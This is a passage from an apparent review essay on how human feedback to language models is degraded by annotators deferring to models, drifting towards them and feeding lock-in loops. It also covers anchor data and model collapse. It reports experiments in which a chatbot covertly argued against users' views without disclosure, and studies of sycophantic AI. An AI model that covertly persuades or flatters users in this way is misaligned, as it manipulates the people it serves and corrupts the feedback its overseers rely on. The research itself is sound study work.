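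Showing raters alternatives did little to protect them from Sonnet's mistakes. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right candidate only 11 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The candidates appeared in random order without Sonnet's confidence, so the explanations may have persuaded raters.

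### Help that leaves the judgement to people

A model can help annotators without giving them a verdict by reorganising what they read. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on preference labels in *DxHF*. Their interface uses a model to split two long answers into short claims, links similar claims across the answers and fades claims that seem less relevant. In a study with 160 people, annotators chose the better answer 66.3 percent of the time with the interface and 61.6 percent without it, but took about 18 seconds longer per comparison when using it. The gain in accuracy was larger among people who felt less certain.

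The study counted an answer as "better" if an earlier annotator had preferred it in a dataset from Anthropic, so the standard was itself a human opinion. The study also used only ten comparisons. The interface isn't neutral either, since it relies on a model to select the relevant claims. The researchers also say it suits factual comparisons more than judgements of tone or style, which a list of claims largely removes.

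Breaking a task into parts helps only if the parts cover what people need to judge. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to divide questions into smaller ones, and people answered those for which the model's answers were uncertain. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but didn't improve on deception. The smaller questions were apparently about the topic of a conversation, not whether the speaker was being deceptive.

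Asking people to consider both sides has shown some promise. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people discuss difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75 percent of them. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate on questions it got wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

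Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people talking to a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the participants' own knowledge probably explained part of this success. Someone who answers the questions they know the answers to and defers to the model on the rest can outperform it without catching a flaw in its reasoning. That advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

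These results suggest that help is most useful when people can check it themselves and it doesn't tell them what to conclude. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise warns that raters may always defer to an assistant that has "spoon-fed" them an answer with a persuasive explanation. Developers who want to show a model's verdicts can wait until annotators have given their own. *WhoSaidIt* did this, which kept the annotators' first judgements intact and let an expert review disagreements later. The extra step takes time, but it shows how often people and the model disagreed before either could influence the other.

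Keeping annotators' first judgements matters because developers may describe assisted labels simply as human. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let annotators consult search engines and chatbots while choosing between answers, and call the result "human annotation". Their rules forbid relying entirely on a chatbot and make the annotator responsible for the final choice. The help seems to have improved their reward model, which initially averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Adding data checked by people without help raised the average to 71.4. It reached 72.1 when annotators also saw model-written notes on each comparison, including guidelines for judging it, and 74.2 with the full procedure, which added search engines and chatbots.

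Most of the gain therefore came with the full procedure, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of chatbots from that of search engines. The result is still a good argument for giving annotators tools. But if another developer used such labels as the human standard for measuring a model's bias, they would partly be comparing the model with the chatbots that the annotators had consulted.

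## Whether people come to judge as the model does

Preference drift can affect annotators even when they label without a model's help. To tell drift apart from copying, researchers have to record people's judgements before the model answers the same item, or after people have stopped using the model.

### From a slight bias to a larger one

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced how a small bias passed from people to a model and then to other people. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending sad and happy expressions, so they knew exactly half of the groups were more sad. Participants answered "more sad" 53.1 percent of the time. The bias was strongest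 in the first of four blocks and shrank with practice.

The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers. On 300 new groups, again half of them sad, it answered "more sad" 65.3 percent of the time. The same network was 96 percent accurate and almost unbiased when trained on the correct answers, so the bias came from the labels.

Noise in the labels explains why the bias grew. Participants were right only 63 percent of the time, so the faces were a poor guide to what a person would answer. A network trained on such noisy labels can predict more of them correctly by overpredicting the common one. Glickman and Sharot tested this with two artificial sets of labels, each 53 percent "more sad". The network reproduced the 3-point bias when the labels were otherwise correct. When the labels were random, it answered "more sad" every time, which is the best strategy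 if nothing in the faces predicts the label.

A new group of 50 people worked with the network trained on the first group's answers. On their own, they answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 33 percent of the trials where the two answers differed, and almost never where they matched.

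Their first answers also changed, though people gave these before the network answered and so could not have been copying it. They chose "more sad" in 50.7 percent of the first 50 trials and 61.4 percent of the last 50. By then they had moved about three-quarters of the way from their own baseline to the network's rate.

Nobody trained a second network on this group's answers, so the experiment covers only one pass from people to a model to other people. The bias might have grown, levelled off or faded in later rounds.

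### Human partners and false labels

Glickman and Sharot tested whether people would pass on the bias in the same way by replacing the network with 50 people. These people studied 100 answers from the original participants and then judged new groups of faces. They answered "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, not significantly different from the original 53.1 percent. Another group then worked with their answers and did not become significantly more biased.

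The network's answers were more biased than the human partners' answers, and participants knew that the network was an AI. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers misled two further groups about whether their partner was a human or an AI.

| Actual partner | What the researchers told participants | Changed answer when partner disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers over baseline |
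|---|---|---|---|
| Network | An AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | An AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Participants who believed their partner was an AI yielded to their partner two to three times as often as those who believed it was a person, regardless of which it really was. The bias in participants' first answers depended on both the partner's actual bias and how the partner was described. People learned less from the network when the fact that it was an AI was concealed, but they still learned from it.

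This suggests that annotators may learn more readily from text they know a model wrote, at least if they think AI is good at the task. But the workers who labelled New Yorkers' quotes accepted suggestions about equally often whether or not the heading mentioned AI, perhaps because those who weren't told guessed that the suggestions came from AI.

### Dots and photographs

The faces experiment began with a human bias. In a second experiment, Glickman and Sharot built a bias into an algorithm themselves. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going right, then showed them the algorithm's estimates, which were about 25 points too high on average. People again gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's, and these went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, the shift was about 5 points.

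So people adopted between a twelfth and a fifth of this algorithm's bias, far less than in the faces experiment. An error of 25 points may be easier to notice, and people also had fewer trials to learn the bias.

An accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Learning from a model is therefore harmful only where the model is wrong, or where a developer needs an independent opinion. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large, so asking annotators whether a model has changed their judgement would probably not reveal much.

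A third experiment used a question of opinion. One hundred people looked at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4 percent of the time. After seeing pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed White men, they chose him 38.2 percent of the time. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead went from 28.4 to 27.3 percent.

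This is closer to the experience of annotators, who mostly read a model's output without seeing its judgment of their choices. But the pictures may only have brought a familiar stereotype to mind for a few minutes. All the measurements came soon after exposure, and Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to establish how long the effects last.

### Whether human feedback taught models to overuse words

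Language use over several years provides evidence from outside the laboratory. Chatbots are known for overusing certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". If annotators reward those words, models will use them more. If people then pick up the words from models, annotators may come to reward them more strongly. Different studies have examined each half of this loop.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) examines the half of the feedback loop that runs from people to models. Juzek and Ward had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. The base version had learned only to predict text, while the Instruct version had also learned from preference labels. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51 times in the Instruct version's, while "underscore" appeared 4 and 125 times.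 Preference labels are the most plausible cause, but the Instruct version also had other extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the labels' effect.

The researchers therefore tested whether people like such words. They recruited 400 Prolific workers, 90 percent of them in Africa, because AI companies often hire annotators in poorer countries. Participants compared pairs of abstracts that had similar content and length but differed in how many of the overused words they contained. The researchers excluded nearly half of the data for failed attention checks and similar problems. In the remaining 4,039 choices, participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time.

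Even such a slight preference can change a model a good deal. By the reward model formula, 52.4 percent corresponds to a lead of about 0.1 in reward. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer as follows:

change in odds = e^(lead in reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. The odds rise by a factor of about 2.6 if β is 0.1 and about 120 if it is 0.02. Real training may not raise the odds that much, and a reward model could miss such a small lead altogether. But by this calculation, a preference that annotators would hardly notice in themselves could become obvious in a chatbot's prose.

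We can learn little about "delve" itself from this result, because Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing it or any of 20 other notorious words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 201 participants in India tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, though the overall result was inconclusive. "Nuanced" may have put people off in the later study too. The version with more overused words won only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 percent when it didn't.

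Both experiments took place after ChatGPT had become popular, so they can't distinguish a preference for these words that shaped the models from one that people acquired by reading chatbots' answers. Nearly all the overused words were also becoming more common before ChatGPT. Annotators tend to be young and may have passed on the habits of their generation, which could explain part of the pattern.

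### Words that people picked up from chatbots

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied the half of the feedback loop in which models influence people. They chose speech because people can paste a chatbot's words into an email, but not into an unscripted conversation. The current version of the paper covers 824,634 podcast episodes selected for spontaneous speech, the latest from April 2026.

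The researchers estimated how common each word that ChatGPT favours would have been without ChatGPT, by combining other words whose use had followed the same path before November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44 percent more common than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95 percent confidence interval 22 to 63). The rise was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, though this is less certain, and sports podcasts showed no rise.

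Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, they found no such increase, which makes it hard to attribute the whole change to an existing trend.

The podcasts can't show how any particular speaker came to use a word. Someone might have learned "delve" from ChatGPT, or from a colleague who had. If words spread in both ways, a developer couldn't rule out drift by hiring only people who never use chatbots.

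Yakura and colleagues tested direct influence by having 496 Prolific workers play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each pair of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug", the researchers randomly chose which one the chatbot would use. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63 percent of the time. Only 15 of the 496 noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

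The choice between two words resembles a preference label, but the participants had no strong reason to prefer either. Choosing "mug" over "cup" is very different from deciding which of two medical explanations is better. People also copy each other's words in conversation, and the researchers describe the effect as similar in size to the one earlier studies found between humans.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, ending 15 percent below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below it in a general sample. By then the word had become a well-known sign of AI writing, and newer versions of ChatGPT used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, remained more common than expected.

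People may therefore turn against a habit once they associate it with AI, as some of Juzek and Ward's participants apparently did. Developers can encourage this, as OpenAI did when it instructed Project Lily contractors to mark down "AI-speak". Drift is more likely to last in features that nobody has pointed out.

### Writing and working with an opinionated assistant

Other experiments have looked at opinions. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with an assistant set up to present it either favourably or unfavourably. According to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), participants' writing took on the assistant's slant, and their answers to a survey afterwards moved the same way. The assistant may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted their answers to match what they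 had just written. Either way, a survey taken so soon can't show whether the change lasted.

Later research suggests that experts are also susceptible. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in cause-and-effect statistics analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of several analytical decisions with two defensible options, the researchers randomly chose which one the agent would favour. The specialists went along with the agent on 86 percent of these decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

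More than half of them considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent at all. Asking annotators to justify their labels would therefore not reliably show whose judgement the labels reflect. These people had the agent's advice in front of them, so the experiment, like the studies of suggested labels, shows that people defer to advice while they work, but not how they would analyse the next dataset alone.

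The same distinction matters for claims that AI is making people think alike. Sourati and colleagues review evidence that writing on Reddit and in scientific papers has become less varied. They also describe a 2025 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which Indians who used an AI assistant to write about topics such as food produced essays more like those of Americans. But AI-assisted texts can become more alike without any change in the writers' preferences, because part of the wording comes from the same few models. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge a lack of long-term studies of how relying on these models affects thinking.

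### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence against large drift comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

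Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. A short experiment in which a model argues its case can therefore greatly overstate how much opinions move when people use a chatbot for other things.

Even the larger effects of open persuasion tend to fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted opinions by 12.9 percentage points right after a conversation, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026. The effects faded more slowly in earlier experiments on political campaigns. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and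 a third in the United States.

People's views might change without their switching sides. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations with an AI that left people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. The researchers found no effect when the AI tried to strengthen people's views instead. An annotator who had become less confident might label less consistently, or rely more on whatever help was available.

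Velez and colleagues' result is an imperfect guide to annotation. Their participants encountered the arguments only when they happened to discuss the policy, whereas annotators may read model answers for hours every day. People also tend to have a view of economic policy already, but may never have considered whether a good answer should open with a summary. The small effect on political opinion is a good reason to doubt that models easily change annotators' values. It is a weaker reason to doubt that models easily change their taste in tone, length or layout, where annotators have less of a prior view to defend.

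### How far paid annotators might drift

Several of these experiments recruited workers from Prolific, so their participants resemble some of the people who supply human feedback. But none followed people paid to judge model outputs for months, and none measured which of two chatbot answers people preferred after exposure to a model. Any estimate for annotators therefore has to be extrapolated from other kinds of judgement.

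In the earlier hypothetical, 40 percent of people prefer answer A and a chatbot favours A. A shift of 1 or 2 points, similar to those left after weeks of covert argument or some time after open persuasion, would raise A's share to 41 or 42 percent. A shift as large as the one at the end of the faces experiment would raise it to just over 51 percent and make A the majority choice. That experiment used split-second judgements and showed people the network's answer after every trial. Annotators get similar feedback if they check each choice against a chatbot, or if their software shows them a model's label afterwards, but many never see a model's answer.

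Drift as large as that in the persuasion studies would therefore seldom reverse a clear preference, but it could matter more for close comparisons and for style. The drift may also fade less than those studies suggest, because annotators keep returning to the same model rather than having a single conversation with it.

A data company could measure drift in its own workforce by giving new annotators a fixed set of comparisons, repeating some of them every few weeks, and checking whether their choices move towards the model's. Because annotators also learn the project's guidelines over that time, the company would need a second group that follows the same guidelines but judges only answers written by people. If only the choices of annotators who read model answers moved towards the model's, exposure to the model would be the likely cause.

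## The lock-in hypothesis: models that learn from the people they influence

If annotators' preferences drift towards a model, and developers train the next model on those preferences, the next round of drift starts where the last one ended. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that repeated rounds could entrench beliefs across a population. Models learn what people believe and repeat it back to them, then learn it again from people who have become more confident. The hypothesis predicts that people will eventually agree on something false and that new evidence will hardly change their minds. On questions with no right answer, one set of values would become dominant and the alternatives would fade. The paper is about chatbot users in general, but it includes preference labels among the routes by which their beliefs would reach the next model.

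### Counting the same evidence twice

In the paper's formal model, a group of users and one AI model try to estimate an unknown number. Each round, users take their own measurements, which are noisy but right on average. They combine these with the AI's estimate, giving more weight to whichever seems more certain. The AI combines the users' estimates in the same way. Its estimate therefore already includes the users' earlier ones, but users treat it as independent and count the same evidence again. This makes them overconfident, and the AI then learns from their overconfident estimates.

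Lock-in occurs when

number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1. One user's evidence counts for a tenth of its value in the AI's estimate, and then for a hundredth with each of the 100 users, so together they gain one full extra copy of it. With both weights at 0.05, the first extra copy counts for only a quarter of the original and the next for a sixteenth, so the copies shrink toward zero. When the product is above the threshold of 1, each copy is larger than the one before. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group then never settles on the true value, but that it does when the product is 1 or less.

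The weights may shrink as the group grows, which would make 0.1 harder to exceed than it sounds. According to the paper, people may give less weight to a poll of millions than to a conversation with a few friends. If training averages everyone's labels, each person's weight is inversely proportional to the number of people, so adding users brings the group no closer to lock-in.

The theorem also doesn't give the size of the error. Above the threshold, the equations give each round's measurements less weight in the final belief than those of the round before. With 100 users and a product of 1.1, the weight falls by about 5 percent per round, so the final belief effectively depends only on the first few dozen rounds. Those rounds contain thousands of independent measurements, so although the error would be permanent, it would typically be only about 2 percent of the error in a single measurement.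 The error would be much larger if the early measurements all erred in the same direction, as people's judgements often do.

A model can learn to ignore repeated evidence if the repeats are identified. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small language models artificial evidence reports, some of which only repeated earlier ones. After eight repeats, models with ordinary training had changed their estimates by about as much as a move from 50 to 73 percent. Models trained to ignore repeats changed theirs by 89 to 91 percent less on the scale the paper used. However, every report included its source, whereas a label copied from a chatbot looks like a new observation. A developer would have to find the copies before applying this method.

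Feedback can also mislead a single rational person. The 2026 paper *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* considers a user whose chatbot supplies only examples that fit the user's current theory, and concludes that the conversation makes the user no more likely to find the right theory.

### One hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run on OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 Nano. Each agent held a short belief about one of four topics from Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit. Every round, the agents consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to the group's beliefs. They then updated their own beliefs according to a level of trust the researchers assigned. A larger model scored each belief from 0 to 1, with the ends of the scale representing two extreme positions.

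On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a cancer diagnosis. The agents began in two camps on this question, with an average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The researchers report the same pattern across eight runs.

The instructions made this outcome likely. They described the authority as an expert, forbade agents to call the issue complex, and required them to take an unambiguous position. The agents received no new evidence during the simulation. And because every agent was the same model, they may have been moving towards that model's own opinion instead of amplifying the group's. In one published exchange, an agent who believed that Ginsburg had lost her legacy through pride reversed its view after consulting the authority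 once, even though its trust in the authority was only "slightly elevated". In the eight-week experiment with covert argument, people were much harder to persuade, at least on economic policy. The simulation shows how lock-in could happen among very compliant agents, but not how likely it is among people.

### Chat data around new versions of GPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to OpenAI's models. Their data include 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year, starting in April 2023. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use, then had a language model list the concepts that each user mentioned or implied. The main analysis used only the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

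The researchers arranged the concepts in a tree, grouping specific ideas into broader and broader clusters. To measure diversity, they picked pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest cluster that contained both. Diversity is 1 if that cluster is typically the whole tree, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. The scale is logarithmic, so in a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 0.5 if the smallest shared cluster typically contains a thousand.

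The researchers first tested whether diversity fell over time. It fell among GPT-4 conversations but rose among GPT-3.5 conversations. They then tested whether diversity began to fall faster, or rise more slowly, when the website switched to a new version of a model. They fitted one curve to the period before each switch and another to the period after it, and compared their slopes where they met. This method, called a regression kink design, assumes that everything else that affects diversity changes smoothly at that date.

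On the main measure, the slope turned significantly downward at all three switches with enough data. The result held up well on other measures for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the January 2024 version of GPT-4. It was weaker for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, where only one of five other measures showed a significant fall and one went in the opposite direction.

The researchers also followed the most active 1 percent of users, to check whether the same people became less diverse after a switch. They controlled for each user's identity, the date, language, conversation length and other factors. The estimated effect was negative on all six measures but significant on only two, and it narrowly missed significance on the main one (p = 0.07). The agreement among the six measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all come from overlapping sets of the same conversations.

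### Influence, or a change in use?

The main difficulty is that a new version can change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for. If an update makes the chatbot better at long stories, more people may use it to write fiction. The mix of topics would then start to change at the switch, just as the hypothesis predicts, without any change in anyone's beliefs. The kink method can account for changes that happen smoothly in the background, but it can't rule this one out because the switch itself causes it.

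WildChat's history makes this a practical concern. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024, *WildChat*) ran the website without requiring accounts and suspended access to GPT-4 from July to October 2023 for lack of money. They found that toxic replies, most of which were probably sexual, fell sharply after an OpenAI update on June 27, 2023. The update was apparently the switch to the June version of GPT-3.5, one of the two switches with the strongest results. Users who wanted sexual content may have left or asked for something else once the chatbot began to refuse.

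The mix of tasks also changed. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that writing tasks grew from 22.8 to 55.3 percent of WildChat conversations over a somewhat longer period, while simple factual questions fell from 32.2 to 16.6 percent. A user who asks for a story about a religious war mentions many value-laden concepts, but these are poor evidence of what the user believes because they belong to the story.

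Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months. Individual users' habits barely changed. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. The study measured broad features such as the type of task, not values, so people's beliefs could still have changed. But its results show that a trend among all users isn't enough to conclude that each of them changed.

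Following the same users helps account for changes in who used the product, but not in what they used it for. A person who starts using a better version to debug code may mention fewer political ideas, and one who settles into a routine may cover fewer topics for reasons unrelated to the model's opinions. WildChat also identifies people only by anonymized IP addresses, so one "user" may be several people on a shared network. The most active 1 percent are unusual even among WildChat's users, who are already an unusual population. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that the free site may have attracted people from countries where ChatGPT is banned and people looking for prohibited content.

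A loop requires both that the new version affected users and that it had learned from people whom an earlier version influenced. The study assumes the second condition, because OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training data to check it. The first could be true without a loop. People's follow-up questions depend on the chatbot's answers, so a version that mentions fewer ideas could narrow their messages for the length of a conversation.

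The chat data therefore can't separate the chatbot's influence on people from changes in how they use it. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity fell. They recommend randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. A company could also give a random half of its users the new version and keep the rest on the old one. It would then have to ask both groups the same questions away from the chatbot, since people would still use the two versions for different tasks.

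### Copying and drift: an illustration

The effect of a loop depends heavily on whether annotators copy the model or come to agree with it. In an illustration with invented numbers, 40 percent of people prefer answer A when they judge unaided, as in the earlier hypothetical. This figure is h, and the model's preference for A is measured on the same scale. Each round of training adds a bias b of 2 points, perhaps because the model exaggerates a pattern in the labels, as the network in the faces experiment did.

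In the first case, annotators copy a share e of their labels from the current model and judge the rest unaided:

next model = (1 − e) × h + e × current model + b

The model stops changing when the next model equals the current one, which happens at

final model = h + b / (1 − e)

If annotators copy 1 percent of labels, the final error is 2.02 points, barely above the 2 points that training would add without copying. The error is 2.86 points if they copy 30 percent, and 20 points if they copy 90 percent. Moderate copying from the model being trained does little harm here. Copying from an unrelated chatbot with a strong preference of its own can do much more harm, as in the earlier hypothetical.

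In the second case, nobody copies, but people's own preferences move 5 percent of the way towards the model each round. Each new model equals people's current preferences plus the bias of 2 points, so people move 0.1 points every round. In this calculation, they keep moving until they reach the end of the scale. The table shows how far each model is from what people originally preferred.

| Round | 1% copied | 30% copied | 90% copied | No copying, 5% drift |
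|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 19.9 | 6.9 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

However many labels are copied from the model, the remaining ones still record h and pull every new model back towards it. This correction disappears when people's preferences drift, because every label, though honest, records a preference that has already moved.

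A developer would struggle to notice either problem by comparing each model with its own training labels, because the gap is 2 points in every round of both cases. Asking a few people to label without any help would expose copying but not drift, because those people's views would also have shifted.

The drift in this example is slow, and it continues without limit only if people never move back. Suppose that each round they also return 5 percent of the way to their original preference. Drift then stops once they have moved 2 points, and the model's error levels off at 4. Since the effects of persuasion usually fade, this version may be more realistic, though perhaps not for annotators who work with models every day.

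### What anchor data would do

Anchor data are human data that are known to be free of model influence and that developers keep using in later rounds. In the drift example, suppose a share a of the labels in every training set record the original preference h. The final error is then b / a, which is 20 points if anchor data make up 10 percent of the labels, 10 points at 20 percent, and 4 points at 50 percent. The formula is the same as for copying because unaided labels have the same effect there as anchor data have here.

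So even a small anchor keeps the drift from growing without limit, but the limit may be high. A small anchor also has little effect at first. With 10 percent anchor data, the error in round 10 would be 2.8 points instead of 2.9.

Anchor data may be more useful for measurement. If developers compare each new model with the anchor labels, they can see the whole error, not just the latest 2 points. They could then correct the model before people see it, which would remove the bias that causes the drift.

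Suitable data are hard to find. Labels from before the end of 2022 are the safest, but they compare answers from much weaker models. According to Lambert, labels on other models' answers work less well in training. New labels from people who rarely use chatbots would be more relevant, but even these people may have picked up a model's habits second-hand.

An anchor also holds back changes that people have good reason to make. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people whose circumstances keep changing while personal AI assistants pull them towards their own past values. A person without an assistant adapts gradually and stays 20 steps behind the changes. With the default settings and no influence from other people, an assistant doubles this lag to 40 steps. If the assistant updates its picture of the person five times as fast, the lag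 falls to 24.

In this model, an assistant that follows people quickly does less harm because it adds no bias of its own, but in the drift example, following people's current preferences lets the bias build up. A developer who sees that labels have moved away from the anchor therefore has to find out why. If people have turned against a medical answer because the evidence changed, the anchor is out of date. If they have come to like longer answers after reading thousands of them, the anchor may be working as intended.

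### Shared and personalised models

The calculations so far follow an average, but a loop could also make people more alike without moving the average. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models this for writing style. It assumes that each person has a preferred style that never changes, and writes in a mixture of that style and the language model's. The paper compares a fixed language model that everyone shares, a shared one that keeps learning from users' writing, and personalised ones that each learn partly from their own user.

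Suppose that one person prefers to use bullet points in 20 percent of documents and another in 60 percent, while the original model uses them in 80 percent. Both people write halfway between their own preference and the model's. The researchers' formulas then give these long-run results:

| Model | First person | Second person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Shared, fixed | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
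| Shared, learns from both | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Personalised, two-thirds of feedback from its own user | 25% | 55% | 30 points |
| Personalised, all feedback from its own user | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

Updating the shared model on users' writing changes the style the two people are drawn to, from the model's original 80 percent to their own average of 40 percent, but doesn't bring them closer together. Here the loop corrects the model, because training adds no bias and people's preferred styles stay fixed.

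The two shared models preserve the same amount of diversity only if everyone is equally inclined to follow the model. In simulations with 100 writers who differed in that inclination, the shared model that learned from users left less diversity than the fixed one. People who follow a model closely end up near its style, and a model that has learned from everyone has a style near the middle of the group. Personalisation preserved more diversity. On the researchers' main measure, diversity fell from about 0.175 to 0.057 when all the feedback came from the whole group, and to 0.171 when each model learned only from its own user.

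Human feedback most closely matches the case of a shared model that learns from its users, since developers typically combine many annotators' labels to train one model. Personalisation would preserve more variety, but each model could reinforce its own user's mistakes. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Under their formula, though, lock-in is harder with a single user, because the two weights must multiply to more than 1. At least one of them, the user or the model, would have to give the other's beliefs more weight than its own.

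The fixed preferred styles act as an anchor in this model, much as h does in the copying example. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same contrast in older models of opinion. In a 1974 model by DeGroot, people repeatedly average their views with their neighbours' and normally end up agreeing completely. In a 1990 model by Friedkin and Johnsen, people also keep some attachment to their first opinion, and they usually continue to disagree.

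If the preferred styles themselves moved 5 percent of the way towards a shared model each round, the difference between the two people would halve about every 14 rounds and eventually disappear. With the fixed model, both would end up using bullet points in 80 percent of documents. With the model that learns from them, both would end up at 40 percent, so a developer who checked only the average would see no change.

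## Retraining on outputs that people have selected

In the lock-in calculations, people influenced the next model through their beliefs and labels. Theorists have also studied a related case, in which developers train each new model directly on the outputs of the last one. They began with a loop that included no people.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that model collapse begins with the loss of rare material. Later, the outputs barely resemble the original data and often vary much less.

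Chance alone can reduce the variety of what models write. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a regional expression, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the expression, in which case the successor can't learn it. Common expressions are unlikely to disappear this way, but a lost one never comes back, so variety shrinks over the generations. Imperfect training adds errors of its own.

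The researchers trained a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They had it write continuations to make a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Performance worsened when they discarded the original text, but only slightly when they kept a random 10 percent of it in every round.

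Keeping all the earlier data works better still. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, errors on held-out text grew with every generation. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, errors stayed level or fell. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, accumulating data keeps the error below a fixed limit. Successive generations add error in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

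Accumulation doesn't remove all the harm. In the same study, image models trained on accumulated data still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that models trained this way perform worse than a model trained only on real data. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of collapse in the research. It argues that the most alarming predictions wrongly assume developers delete all earlier data each round, but it considers the loss of rare material a real threat.

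### What selection changes

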